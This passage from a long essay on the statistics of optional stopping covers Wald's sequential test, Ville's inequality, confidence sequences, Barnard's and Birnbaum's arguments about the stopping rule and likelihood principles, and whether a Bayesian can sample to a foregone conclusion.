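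The theorem applies to tests of two simple hypotheses using independent observations from one distribution. It compares only tests with a finite average length, and it concerns only that average, so an individual run may still be very long. It also assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true. When Ramdas and Wang set the probability of heads to 0.55, halfway between their hypotheses, the average rose to 234.5 tosses. That is still below 280, but stricter error rates can reverse the comparison. If the observations are normal, the true mean is halfway between the two hypothesised means, and both error rates are 0.1 percent, Wald's test needs about 25 percent more observations on average than the fixed-sample test.

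### What the test leaves out

Wald's test is a plan for reaching one of two decisions, and its two error rates apply to the plan as a whole. Suppose the money runs out after twelve tosses, with nine heads and a ratio of 4.8. The test then gives no decision, because 4.8 is between the boundaries. The experimenter can still use Ville's inequality, which limits the chance of ever reaching 4.8 with a fair coin to 1/4.8, or 21 percent. That guarantee applies to any stopping time, planned or not, but it isn't part of Wald's procedure. Ramdas and Wang distinguish choosing a single stopping time from having a guarantee at all of them.

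A bigger limitation, I'd say for most scientists, is that real alternatives are rarely simple.

A researcher who suspects that a coin favours heads seldom knows by how much. If the true probability of heads is 0.6, a bettor who backs 0.75 loses money in the long run, because the logarithm of the likelihood ratio falls by 0.034 per toss on average. Wald's test will then usually accept that the coin is fair. The same happens if the true probability is anywhere between 0.5 and about 0.63.

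### Averaging over rivals

The remedy, called the method of mixtures, is to divide the initial unit among many bettors, each of whom backs a different rival hypothesis. Their combined wealth is a weighted average of likelihood ratios. If the null hypothesis is true, every bettor is playing a fair game, so the combined wealth is also a test martingale and Ville's inequality applies to it unchanged.

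Ville himself had an early version. *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville (May 1955)*, which appeared in English in 2009, contains a formula for a bettor's capital after r heads in n tosses, where the null hypothesis gives heads probability p:

r! (n − r)! / (n + 1)! ÷ [pʳ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ]

This is the average of the likelihood ratios for all probabilities of heads from 0 to 1, equally weighted. A single bettor can achieve it by putting a fraction (r + 1)/(n + 2) of the current capital on heads after r heads in n tosses, and the rest on tails. This fraction approaches the coin's true probability of heads as the tosses accumulate. With nine heads in twelve tosses and p = 1/2, the capital is 1.4, which is the Bayes factor from the fly example with all values of θ equally credible. The bettor who backed 0.75 from the start has 4.8, but in the long run the averaged bet makes money on a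 coin with any bias, including 0.6.

The weights look like a Bayesian prior, but they don't have to represent anyone's beliefs. Ramdas and colleagues treat them as a way of spreading an investment. A poor choice of weights slows the growth of the bettor's wealth but doesn't affect the error guarantee.

### Confidence sequences

Herbert Robbins ended his 1952 paper by asking for methods that optional stopping would not disrupt too much. From 1967, he and Donald Darling developed some. According to Lai, they began by using a different rival hypothesis and threshold for each successive range of sample sizes and adding up the error probabilities. In 1968, Robbins and his former student David Siegmund found that averaging over the rival hypotheses was much simpler. Robbins brought the work together in *Statistical Methods Related to the Law of the Iterated Logarithm* (1970).

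Their methods yield intervals as well as tests. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value at one sample size fixed in advance. A 95 percent confidence sequence is a sequence of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95 percent chance that *all* of them contain the true value.

For a normal mean, suppose the standard deviation is 1 and imagine a separate betting game against every candidate value μ. In each game, the bettor spreads the money over rivals whose distances from μ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If Sₙ is the sum of the observations, averaging the likelihood ratios gives the bettor a wealth of

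exp[(Sₙ − nμ)² / (2(n + 1))] / √(n + 1)

The interval at sample size n contains every μ against which the bettor has less than 1/α. Solving for μ gives

x̄ₙ ± √[(n + 1)(ln(n + 1) + 2 ln(1/α))] / n

where x̄ₙ is the sample mean. The true mean can drop out of an interval only if the bettor in its own game reaches 1/α, and by Ville's inequality the chance of that ever happening is at most α.

The fixed-sample interval is x̄ₙ ± 1.96/√n. The table compares the half-widths of the 95 percent intervals.

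| Observations | Fixed-sample interval | Confidence sequence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.620 | 0.961 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.327 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.114 | 1.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 0.0390 | 1.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00196 | 0.00445 | 2.27 |

An experimenter who wants to look without limit needs about 306 observations to get an interval as narrow as the fixed-sample interval at 100. This interval's guarantee holds for any number of looks, whereas 100 equally spaced looks at the fixed-sample interval raise the chance of at least one miss to 37.4 percent.

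Robbins and Siegmund showed how to choose other weights so that the intervals shrink at the rate of the law of the iterated logarithm, √(2 ln ln n / n), for observations with standard deviation 1. Intervals that shrank appreciably faster would be certain to miss the true mean eventually. In *Confidence sequences*, Ramdas (2018) reports a modern version whose intervals are at most twice as wide as the fixed-sample interval over five orders of magnitude of sample size.

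Ramdas also proves that covering the true value at all sample sizes together is equivalent to covering it at every stopping time. If all the intervals contain the true value, so does the one at which the experimenter happens to stop. Conversely, if the chance of a miss somewhere in the sequence were above 5 percent, the rule "stop at the first miss" would have an error rate above 5 percent. The experimenter therefore doesn't need a stopping rule.

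A confidence sequence also provides a test, which rejects a mean of 0 as soon as 0 falls outside the interval. If the mean is 0, the chance of ever rejecting it is at most 5 percent. If the mean is anything else, the intervals eventually exclude 0, so the test has a power of 1. The statistician Jerzy Neyman called this theory "a remarkable achievement". Lai notes, however, that limits on time and resources made open-ended tests infeasible. An experimenter who runs out of money early still has at most a 5 percent chance of rejecting a true mean of 0, but is no longer certain to detect a real effect.

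The formula above also relies on normal observations with a known standard deviation. Statisticians have since relaxed both assumptions. For example, *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025) gives a formula for bounded observations that adapts to their variance. Composite null hypotheses were harder, because a bet must then be fair or unfavourable under every distribution the hypothesis allows. According to Ramdas and colleagues, the first general methods for these hypotheses date to 2017 and led to e-processes.

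## The argument that the stopping rule is irrelevant, 1947 to 1988

A test martingale limits errors under every stopping rule. In 1947, George Barnard made a different suggestion, that the stopping rule is irrelevant to what the data show. If he was right, a measure of evidence should ignore the rule, and p-values' dependence on it counts against them.

### An intention locked in the experimenter's head

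Barnard put the idea that the stopping rule is irrelevant to L. J. Savage in conversation in the summer of 1952. He argued that the design of a sequential experiment is what the experimenter intended to do. As Savage recalled the argument in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, that intention is "locked up inside his head", where the people judging the experiment cannot get at it. At first, Savage was shocked to hear a fellow statistician defend something "so patently wrong", but by 1959 he found it hard to understand how people could reject something "so patently right". He said he had never been comfortable with Barnard's argument, and it was not what changed his mind.

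Livengood's *Counting Experiments* reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that experiments that differ only in their stopping rules differ only in what somebody intended. The second is that a difference in intention alone makes no difference to the evidence. He imagines two pollsters who go door to door together with one clipboard. One means to stop after 50 voters and the other after finding 19 who support the liberal candidate, and the fiftieth voter is the nineteenth supporter. If half of all voters support the candidate, the p-value is 0.060 under the first plan and 0.043 under the second. It is hard to believe that the same answers are significant for one pollster but not for the other.

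The philosopher and error statistician Deborah Mayo objects that an experimenter's intentions also lie behind the sample size, the hypothesis and everything else in the design. Livengood replies that a finished sample has a certain size whatever anyone intended, while a stopping rule is only an intention. But a stopping rule can be built into the equipment. A trap could shut automatically after the third red-eyed fly, and anyone could inspect the mechanism to find out when it would have shut, which is a fact the p-value depends on. Mayo (2015), in *"Intentions" is the new code word for "error probabilities"*, recommends reading "error probabilities" wherever critics of frequentist methods complain about "intentions".

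Fletcher took a similar view in 2019. He pointed out that courts establish people's intentions every day, and that scientists routinely describe what they would have done if an experiment had gone differently. When two collaborators have different plans in mind, he thought the stopping rule was ambiguous but not therefore irrelevant. An analyst can work out the result under each plan and report both.

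Livengood's own, odder solution is to suggest that experiments are artefacts, like statues, and that a maker's intentions can affect which artefacts exist. A meteor that happens to look like a statue is not a statue. On this view, the two pollsters may have carried out two experiments even though they shared a clipboard.

### Barnard's retreat

At the 1959 meeting, Barnard no longer defended the principle in every case. After a long correspondence with the statistician Maurice Bartlett, he had come to separate two kinds of problem. He still thought the stopping rule irrelevant when an investigator has to choose among several hypotheses that each give the data a definite probability, because likelihood ratios are enough to compare them. When the question is whether the data agree with a single hypothesis, there is no second hypothesis with which to form a likelihood ratio. The investigator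 has to rank the possible results by how badly they fit, and Barnard now accepted that the stopping rule matters to this ranking.

His example of a test without a rival hypothesis was Daniel Bernoulli's, from the eighteenth century. Bernoulli asked whether the planes of the planets' orbits were too close together to have arisen at random. He concluded that they were, although no theory of the origin of the solar system gave a probability for such an arrangement.

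Barnard's retreat surprised Savage. He argued that a hidden intention is hidden whether or not the investigator has specified a rival hypothesis, so Barnard's original argument should apply to both kinds of problem or to neither. Barnard answered that he still accepted the argument for a choice among simple hypotheses, and that his 1947 paper had implied this restriction, though more by luck than foresight. Savage seems to have had the stronger argument. Barnard's distinction makes sense if the case for ignoring the stopping rule rests on likelihood ratios, but not if it rests on intentions being hidden.

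Savage also doubted that scientists often lack a rival hypothesis. He said that even research on extrasensory perception has a fairly clear alternative, which is that a gifted subject would score above chance, though probably not by much.

### Freedom to stop at any time

In 1963, Savage and the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman presented Bayesian statistics to readers of *Psychological Review*. They offered the irrelevance of stopping rules as a practical benefit. In a passage that Fletcher quotes, they wrote that an experimenter can do without a plan altogether. Fatigue, a phone call, an empty budget or a rough feeling that the data already make the case are all acceptable reasons to stop.

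A frequentist would have trouble calculating a p-value for such an experiment. Later writers turned this kind of difficulty into arguments for the stopping rule principle. In 2019, Fletcher examined and rejected five arguments that were meant to work without assuming a Bayesian or likelihoodist theory of evidence. One was Barnard's argument from intentions, and three others were about scientific practice.

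The philosopher Jan Sprenger argued in 2009 that scientists who fake data risk exposure when others fail to replicate their results, but that nobody can catch them lying about when they had planned to stop collecting data. Fletcher answered with the case of Joseph Weber, who announced in the late 1960s that he had detected gravitational waves. Other groups obtained his design and analysis plan, including his rules for starting and stopping, and could not reproduce the result. By 1977, Weber had lost all credibility on the subject. His case shows that replication can discredit a finding whatever its stopping rule, but since Weber had been open about his rule, it is less clear that replication would expose a lie about one.

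The impracticality argument is that an experimenter cannot list everything that might end an experiment, such as a meteor hitting the laboratory. Fletcher replied that analysts need only the probability of stopping at each point and can neglect very small probabilities, as physicists neglect very small forces.

If the stopping rule matters and nobody recorded it, the data seem useless. Berger and Wolpert imagined an experimenter who forgot to write the rule down and then died. Fletcher said that one could ask the experimenter's colleagues, analyze the data under several plausible rules or repeat the experiment. He admitted that ignoring the rule saves effort. But drawing whatever conclusion one likes would save even more, so saving effort is not enough to justify a theory of evidence.

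These replies seem right, though limited. The convenience of treating stopping rules as irrelevant is no reason to think they are. But Fletcher claimed only to have removed some bad arguments, and he set aside the most influential argument.

### Birnbaum's theorem

Savage's case for the stopping rule principle relied on Bayes's theorem, so it gave people who reject prior probabilities no reason to accept the principle. In 1962, the American statistician Allan Birnbaum published a proof of the likelihood principle that doesn't use prior probabilities and starts from two premises that many frequentists found acceptable.

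The first premise, the *sufficiency principle*, is that two results of the same experiment carry the same evidence if they give the same value of a sufficient statistic. A statistic is a summary of the data, and it is sufficient if, given its value, the details it omits have the same probabilities whatever the value of θ. For the biologist who catches exactly 12 flies, the number of white-eyed flies is a sufficient statistic. If nine of them are white-eyed, each of the 220 possible orders has a probability of 1/220, whether white-eyed flies are common or rare in the population. The order therefore provides no further information about θ.

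The second premise goes back to an example that D. R. Cox published in 1958. A fair coin decides which of two instruments will make a measurement. In the version that Mayo (2014) discusses in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, one instrument has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 1,000. Suppose the coin picks the crude instrument, which gives a reading of 2,000. If the true value is 0, the crude instrument gives a reading at least this high with probability 0.023, and the precise one practically never does. Averaging over the coin toss gives a p-value of 0.011, about half the p-value for the crude instrument alone, merely because the coin might have picked the precise one. Cox thought this possibility irrelevant to a reading known to come from the crude instrument.

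The *conditionality principle* generalizes his point. If a coin toss unrelated to θ decides which experiment to perform, the result carries the same evidence as if the experimenter had chosen that experiment from the start.

To prove the likelihood principle for the fly data, imagine a third biologist who tosses a fair coin. On heads, the biologist catches exactly 12 flies. On tails, the biologist stops at the third red-eyed fly. The probabilities of getting nine white-eyed flies and three red-eyed ones are:

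- with heads: 1/2 × 220 θ⁹(1−θ)³ = 110 θ⁹(1−θ)³
- with tails: 1/2 × 55 θ⁹(1−θ)³ = 27.5 θ⁹(1−θ)³

The first is four times the second for every value of θ. Someone who knows only that the third biologist caught nine and three can conclude that the coin landed heads with probability 4/5, and this holds whatever θ is. A report that leaves out the coin in this one case, and is otherwise complete, is therefore a sufficient statistic for the combined experiment. The rest takes three steps:

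1. By conditionality, nine and three from the biologist who planned on 12 flies carries the same evidence as heads followed by nine and three.
2. By sufficiency, heads followed by nine and three carries the same evidence as tails followed by nine and three.
3. By conditionality again, tails followed by nine and three carries the same evidence as nine and three from the biologist who planned to stop at the third red-eyed fly.

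So the two original biologists have the same evidence. The proof works for any two results whose likelihoods are proportional, which gives the likelihood principle.

In the lecture notes *Theory of Inference*, Rougier (2017) uses a loaded coin to make the second step harder to resist. If the coin lands heads with probability 1/5, the two results have the same probability, 44 θ⁹(1−θ)³. Swapping their names then leaves the description of the experiment unchanged. Anyone who thinks that neither names nor anything outside the statistical model matters must treat the two results alike. Rougier regards both assumptions as self-evident.

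The stopping rule principle follows directly because noninformative stopping rules change the likelihood only by a constant factor. Rougier calls the conclusion "nothing short of revolutionary". He extends it to cases in which the probabilities of stopping are unknown but unrelated to θ. We do not need to know these probabilities if our conclusion about θ would be the same whatever their values.

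Peña and Berger (2017), in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, use a similar mixture to show how p-values conflict with the premises. The third biologist could report 0.073 after heads and 0.033 after tails. This satisfies conditionality but violates sufficiency, because two results with the same value of a sufficient statistic get different p-values. The biologist could instead average over the coin and report 0.053 in both cases, which satisfies sufficiency but violates conditionality.

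### Voltages that nobody measured

The likelihood principle also applies to much more than stopping rules. Rougier proves that it rules out any measure of evidence that changes when we change only the probabilities of results that did not occur. Savage had described a useful consequence in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. In his example, children with a serious disease arrive at a clinic at various times, and some parents withdraw their children early. The likelihood splits into one factor for survival and another for arrivals and withdrawals, so an analyst estimating the chance of surviving five years can ignore the second. Savage warned that this assumes the timing is unrelated to the child's prognosis, which doctors would have reason to doubt.

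The statistician John Pratt told the best-known story about results that did not occur, in a published comment on Birnbaum's paper. An engineer measures the voltages of a sample of electron tubes with a very accurate voltmeter. The readings run from 75 to 99 volts, with a mean of 87 and a standard deviation of 4, and a statistician calculates an ordinary confidence interval for the mean. While visiting the laboratory, the statistician notices that the voltmeter only goes up to 100 volts. It would have shown any higher voltage as "over 100", so a frequentist analysis has to allow for readings cut off at 100, even though there were none.

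The engineer then mentions a second voltmeter with a higher range, which would have been used if any tube had gone over 100. The statistician is relieved, because this means the original analysis is correct. But the next day the engineer calls to say that the second meter was broken during the experiment, and the statistician says the data need a new analysis. The engineer is astonished, because a working second meter would not have changed any of the measurements.

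Pratt meant the story to show that it is absurd to let evidence depend on an instrument that nobody used or needed. An error statistician can reply that the interval's 95 percent describes repeated experiments, some of which would have needed the second meter. The correction would also be tiny. With these figures, only about one tube in 1,700 would exceed 100 volts, so the broken meter hardly changes the method's error rate. By contrast, sampling until a result is significant can raise the error rate from 5 percent to 100 percent, and one can share the engineer's astonishment and still think that this increase matters.

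### Which step to reject

Birnbaum's critics have disputed different parts of the proof. James Durbin argued in 1970 that an analyst should apply conditionality only after reducing the data to a minimal sufficient statistic, one that discards everything a sufficient statistic can discard. In the fly mixture, this reduction discards the coin toss when the result is nine and three. The analyst may then no longer condition on the coin, which blocks the first and third steps. Awkwardly, even if the third biologist really tosses a coin, gets heads and catches 12 flies, Durbin's rule forbids an analysis based on the 12-fly plan alone, which is the kind of analysis Cox's example was supposed to justify.

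In 1975 John Kalbfleisch proposed the opposite order, in which one conditions first and restricts sufficiency so that it no longer applies across the two plans. He also distinguished mixtures produced by a real random device from those that exist only in the mathematics. The original biologists never tossed a coin, so their mixture is of the second kind. Birnbaum had called such mixtures hypothetical, and Pratt had criticized him for applying conditionality to them.

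Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, questions the chain that joins the three steps. He treats each principle as a list of pairs of results with the same evidence. The list may link a first result to a second and the second to a third without linking the first to the third, and Evans thinks that adding the missing link needs a separate justification. His example is an experiment that produces two digits, with these probabilities:

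| Digits | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If θ = 1 | 2/12 | 2/12 | 4/12 | 4/12 |
| If θ = 2 | 1/12 | 3/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 |

The first digit is 1 a third of the time under both hypotheses, and the second digit is 1 half the time under both. Neither digit alone gives any evidence about θ, so a stronger form of conditionality allows the analyst to treat either as fixed. Suppose both digits are 1. With either digit fixed, the likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in favour of θ = 1. But the error rates of always choosing the hypothesis with the higher likelihood depend on which digit is fixed. With the first digit fixed, the choice is wrong half the time when θ = 1 and a quarter of the time when θ = 2. With the second fixed, the error rates are two thirds and one sixth. Evans doubts that a frequentist would call these two analyses equivalent. He shows that the stronger form of conditionality,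 once extended by linking such equivalences in chains, gives the likelihood principle without sufficiency. He concludes that the theorem rests on a known flaw in conditionality and is almost vacuous.

Peña and Berger agree that the example is a problem for frequentists who use the stronger principle. But Birnbaum's proof needs conditionality only for a coin toss that chooses between experiments, and with this weaker version the proof still requires the sufficiency principle. They also defend the proof's chain of equivalences, because if each result has one evidential meaning, and the first result has the same meaning as the second and the second the same as the third, then the first has the same meaning as the third.

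In *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026) prove a version of the theorem for experiments with finitely many possible results and check it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. They also verify counterparts of all ten of Evans's numbered results, so the mathematics on both sides is sound. The remaining disagreement is over whether a single function that gives every result of every experiment one evidential value is the right way to represent evidence. Once we accept such a function, the chain holds automatically.

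Mayo objects that the proof both uses the mixture and discards it. She takes conditionality to mean that when we know which experiment produced the data, we should use that experiment's error probabilities and not average over the coin toss. In her view, the second step of the proof concerns an inference calculated within the mixture, where both results get a p-value of 0.053. The first and third steps would then require 0.053 to equal both 0.073 and 0.033. She concludes that an error statistician can accept sufficiency and conditionality and still report different p-values for the two plans.

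Dawid (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, answers that this is not Birnbaum's principle. Birnbaum's conditionality principle states that two results are equivalent, but not how to analyze either. Peña and Berger find a similar change in Mayo's sufficiency principle. She applies it to the number a method produces within the mixture, while Birnbaum applied it to the conclusion the scientist finally draws. By Birnbaum's standard, reporting 0.073 after heads and 0.033 after tails violates sufficiency, and the proof holds. Evans (2014), in a discussion with the same title, accepts Mayo's reasoning but does not think it completely disposes of the theorem either.

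Birnbaum's theorem is logically valid despite these objections. But Mayo shows that a frequentist can consistently hold principles that sound much like Birnbaum's, and come from the same examples, without accepting the likelihood principle. Frequentists who thought they had accepted Birnbaum's premises may have accepted only Mayo's similar principles.

In a 1975 comment that Mayo quotes, Birnbaum himself blamed one of his premises, his "unqualified equivalence formulation of conditionality", for having led to "the monster of the likelihood axiom". By 1968, he had already come to find the likelihood principle plausible only for a choice between two hypotheses named in advance, because in other cases it allowed conclusions that were very likely to be seriously misleading. That exception makes sense because Ville's inequality limits how often a likelihood ratio between two such hypotheses can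 be misleading.

The philosopher Greg Gandenberger published a new proof in 2015, designed to withstand the restrictions that Durbin and Kalbfleisch had proposed. One of its premises, the experimental conditionality principle, again makes it irrelevant whether a random process selected the experiment. Livengood disputes this premise for the same reason he rejects Barnard's argument. If intentions help determine which experiments exist, an experiment that somebody set up deliberately may differ in a way that matters from one selected by a coin toss. This reasoning seems to have a serious drawback, because it makes the evidence from a measuring instrument depend on why somebody picked it up.

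### Decisions after a coin toss

Other defenders of the stopping rule principle have tried to show that rejecting it leads to bad decisions. Sprenger's argument, the last of five that Fletcher examined in 2019, targets tests that keep the type I error rate fixed under the actual stopping rule. Sprenger showed that preferring such a test leads to incoherent choices. Fletcher replied that the same proof works against someone who ignores the stopping rule and accepts or rejects the hypothesis at random. The incoherence comes from holding the error rate fixed, and a frequentist can instead let it fall as the sample grows.

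Berger and Wolpert's 1988 argument does not depend on tests of this kind. They suppose that someone would act differently on the same data under two stopping rules. For example, frequentists often want an estimate to be unbiased, or correct on average over repeated experiments. With nine white-eyed flies and three red-eyed ones, the unbiased estimate of θ is 9/12, or 0.750, if the plan was to count 12 flies, and 9/11, or 0.818, if the plan was to stop at the third red-eyed fly.

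Suppose a fair coin again chooses the plan, and the flies appear in a particular order with the third red-eyed one last. This order is equally probable under both plans, whatever θ is. Someone who follows conditionality and prefers unbiased estimates will report 0.750 after heads and 0.818 after tails. If θ is 0.75, these estimates have squared errors of 0 and 0.0046, or 0.0023 on average. Reporting the average of the two estimates, 0.784, in both cases gives a squared error of 0.0012. The reduction is the same for every value of θ, because it equals the square of half the difference between the two estimates.

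One policy dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the truth is, and sometimes better. A policy that reports the average for this sequence, but otherwise matches the original policy, dominates the original. Berger and Wolpert conclude that the stopping rule should not affect the decision.

Fletcher accepts the calculation and most of the assumptions, including that there are decisions for which errors cause losses of this kind and the experiment provides the only relevant evidence. He rejects conditionality. The two biologists' tests reject a true null hypothesis 1.9 and 3.3 percent of the time, so a biologist who tosses a coin to choose between them rejects a true null hypothesis 2.6 percent of the time. If evidence depends partly on how reliably an experiment distinguishes true hypotheses from false ones, then the mixed experiment and the one that the coin selected may provide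 different evidence. Anyone who assumes that they provide the same evidence has already assumed that this difference in reliability does not matter.

This reply also undermines Birnbaum's proof, but it gives up the conditionality principle, which Cox and Mayo want to keep. Mayo uses it to explain why a reading from the crude instrument should not look better because the coin might have picked the precise one. If Fletcher is right, an error statistician needs another explanation, or has to accept that the coin toss can affect the evidence even when everyone knows how it landed.

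## Whether a Bayesian can sample to a foregone conclusion, 1959 to 1996

Savage objected to significance levels because a persistent experimenter can reach any level at will. In the discussion after Savage's London lecture in July 1959, Peter Armitage asked whether the same objection applied to Bayesian methods. When a sample mean is two standard errors from zero, an ordinary test is significant at about the 5 percent level, and a Bayesian with a vague prior finds zero in the tail of the posterior. An experimenter who is certain to reach any significance level should therefore also be able to push zero as far into the tail as they like, even when zero is the true value.

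Savage's answer, in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, was "surely no, under any interpretation". He thought a Bayesian could no more sample to a foregone conclusion than build a perpetual-motion machine. He was right about the example he chose, but Armitage's own case is harder.

### Three more red balls than black

In Savage's example, an urn contains either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. The experimenter draws one ball at a time and puts it back. A red ball is three times as probable if the urn is mostly red as if it is mostly black, and a black ball is a third as probable, so after r red and b black draws the likelihood ratio for "mostly red" is 3^(r−b).

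Suppose the urn is mostly black, and the experimenter wants a ratio above 10 for "mostly red". A lead of two red balls gives a ratio of only 9 and a lead of three gives 27, so at some point the experimenter must have drawn three more red balls than black.

Let h be the chance of ever getting one ball further ahead than now. The next ball is red with probability 1/4, which does it at once. Otherwise the experimenter falls one behind and has to gain two, which has probability h². So

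h = 1/4 + (3/4)h²

The solutions are 1/3 and 1. Black balls outnumber red by three to one in the long run, so the experimenter falls further behind, which rules out 1. The chance of ever getting three ahead is therefore (1/3)³, or 1/27, and the experimenter fails with probability 26/27.

Drawing for longer hardly raises the chance of success. The attempts that succeed take only six draws on average. After 50 draws without success, an experimenter is typically about 25 balls behind, and the chance of ever getting three ahead from there is about one in 23 trillion.

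### The general limit

Savage said that "general principles" already put the chance of failure at 9/10 or more. D. Kerridge published a proof of such a limit in 1963. In *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined when it holds.

The limit follows from counting. Suppose a Bayesian gives a hypothesis a prior probability of 0.5, and an experimenter wants to raise it to 0.95. In 2,000 such experiments, the prior implies that the hypothesis is true in 1,000 and false in 1,000. The experimenter stops whenever the posterior reaches 0.95 and otherwise continues forever. By Bayes' theorem, the experiments that stop must include at least 19 in which the hypothesis is true for every one in which it is false. The hypothesis is true in only 1,000 experiments, so at most 1,000/19, or about 53, of the experiments in which it is false can stop.

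The experimenter therefore has at most a 5.3 percent chance of success if the hypothesis is false. Counting true and false cases together, at most 1,053 of the 2,000 experiments can stop, or 52.6 percent. For a prior probability p and a higher target q, the same reasoning gives:

- chance of ever reaching q: at most p/q
- chance of ever reaching q if the hypothesis is false: at most p(1 − q) / [q(1 − p)]

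For a target of 0.95, the limits are as follows.

| Prior probability | Chance of ever reaching 0.95, at most | The same chance if the hypothesis is false, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.6% | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 94.7% | 47.4% |

The 47.4 percent is so high mostly because of error that was there before the experiment began. Someone who starts out 90 percent sure needs a likelihood ratio of only 2.1 to become 95 percent sure.

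Since p/q is below 1 whenever the target is above the prior, Bayesians can never be certain in advance that an experiment will raise their probability to a given higher value. They also cannot be certain that it will raise their probability at all, because the possible posteriors must average to the prior.

Kerridge's version concerns several equally plausible hypotheses, one of which is true. In *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, Fowlie (2021) extends the proof to unequal priors. With ten equally plausible hypotheses, the probability of the true one falls to 1 percent or lower in at most 9.1 percent of experiments. Fowlie points out that an experimenter who will stop only at such a misleading result could easily sample forever.

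Gherardi (2024), in *Frequentist bounds for Bayesian sequential hypothesis testing*, shows that the stopping rule, even if it is partly random, does not affect the limit on the chance of a misleading Bayes factor. This is because the limit, like Ville's inequality, applies to the chance that the Bayes factor is misleading at any point as the sample grows.

### A true mean of exactly zero

Armitage had asked about the mean of normal observations. Suppose their standard deviation is 1 and a Bayesian uses a flat prior, which gives the same density to every possible mean from minus infinity to infinity. Statisticians call this prior improper because its total is infinite, whereas a probability distribution must total 1. After n observations, Bayes' theorem still gives an ordinary posterior, a normal distribution centred on the sample mean x̄ₙ with standard deviation 1/√n.

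The 95 percent posterior interval is then the same as the fixed-sample confidence interval, x̄ₙ ± 1.96/√n, so if the true mean is zero, the interval is certain to exclude it eventually. An experimenter with unlimited patience can even wait until Zₙ reaches 5, and the Bayesian is then 99.99997 percent sure that the mean is positive. Berger and Wolpert add that if the experimenter stops only when the interval excludes zero, the interval will also usually miss a true mean close to zero.

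*Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* concludes that a Bayesian with a flat prior is assured of giving a true null hypothesis a low posterior probability. This isn't quite right, because a prior spread smoothly over all values gives no probability to a mean of exactly zero, so the data can't lower it. But an experimenter who keeps sampling can move nearly all of the posterior to one side of the true value, which still seems bad.

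A proper prior does not solve the problem. With a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation 1, the 95 percent interval excludes zero when the sum of the n observations exceeds 1.96√(n + 1) in absolute value. This is also certain to happen eventually if the true mean is zero. The general limit still holds because it applies to an average over the prior, and a mean of exactly zero has no prior probability and so adds nothing to that average.

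Savage answered Armitage by changing the example slightly. He supposed that the true mean was negative. An experimenter could then raise the Bayesian's odds on a positive mean tenfold at most one time in ten overall. Savage admitted that the experimenter is almost sure to succeed if the mean is "only very slightly negative", but said the Bayesian had felt very sure from the start that the mean wasn't close to zero. Under the normal prior above, only about one negative mean in 1,250 is within 0.001 of zero.

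This reply is consistent, but it relies on the Bayesian actually having held that opinion. Savage did not take flat priors literally. In his lecture, printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, he imagined weighing a potato on a good balance. Treating all weights as equally credible is a harmless approximation if his opinion hardly varies within several grams of the reading. It fails if he weighed a potato yesterday and this is quite likely the same one, because his prior then peaks sharply at yesterday's weight. A scientist who takes a null hypothesis seriously has a similar peak at zero.

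### Giving zero a probability of its own

Jerome Cornfield, a biostatistician at the US National Institutes of Health, slowly accepted Savage's view. *On becoming a Bayesian* (Greenhouse, 2012) traces the change through their letters. In December 1961, Cornfield still had difficulty with the irrelevance of the stopping rule. In January, he told Savage that his remarks were "beginning to take hold". By the end of February, he felt that after a whole adult life in statistics he was "finally on the verge of understanding the subject".

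In a 1970 paper, Cornfield wrote that Bayesian methods would be difficult to accept if they failed to keep long-run errors down, and argued that they do keep them down. He answered Armitage's problem by arguing that anyone seriously worried about rejecting a true hypothesis must think it might be true, and should therefore give it a prior probability above zero.

Suppose a Bayesian gives a mean of exactly zero a probability of 0.5, and spreads the other 0.5 over a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Bayes factor against zero is

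exp[n Zₙ² / (2(n + 1))] / √(n + 1)

This also equals the bettor's wealth in the normal confidence sequence when the candidate value is zero. If the experimenter stops with Zₙ at 3, the fixed-sample p-value is 0.0027.

| Observations | Bayes factor against zero | Posterior probability of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.6 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 53% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 | 92% |

The same statistically significant result is fairly strong evidence against a mean of zero after 100 observations and strong evidence for it after a million. Statisticians call this conflict between p-values and posterior probabilities Lindley's paradox. To bring the probability that the mean is zero down to 5 percent, the experimenter needs a Zₙ of about 3.3 at 100 observations and 3.9 at 10,000. The required Zₙ keeps rising, and if the mean is zero, the experimenter has at most a 5.3 percent chance of ever reaching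 it.

Berger and Wolpert suggest that the stopping rule might prompt a Bayesian to adopt such a prior. An experimenter who chooses to sample until the sample mean is well away from zero may suspect that the true mean is zero. The rule then affects the prior but not the likelihood. This is reasonable, though it means a Bayesian may still want to know why the experiment stopped.

### Cox's complaint and Savage's answer

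D. R. Cox objected that this kind of prior partly prejudges the issue. After a very long experiment with a very small sample mean, the true mean must be either exactly zero or within a narrow band near zero, roughly 1/√n wide. In the case of a million observations, the sample mean is 0.003. A band of width 0.001 around it has a prior probability of about 0.0002, while zero has 0.5. Zero ends up more probable largely because its prior probability was about 2,500 times that of the band.

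Cox wanted to know whether the data were consistent with a mean of zero. He thought the tail area used in a p-value answers this without effectively ruling out very small effects beforehand. He saw the practical importance of such effects as a separate issue.

I. J. Good proposed a different prior, whose density rises towards infinity near zero. With this prior, a Bayesian could conclude after 10¹⁰⁰ observations that the mean was very slightly different from zero. Good saw the smooth prior as a simplification adequate for someone who knows they will never run more than, say, a million trials.

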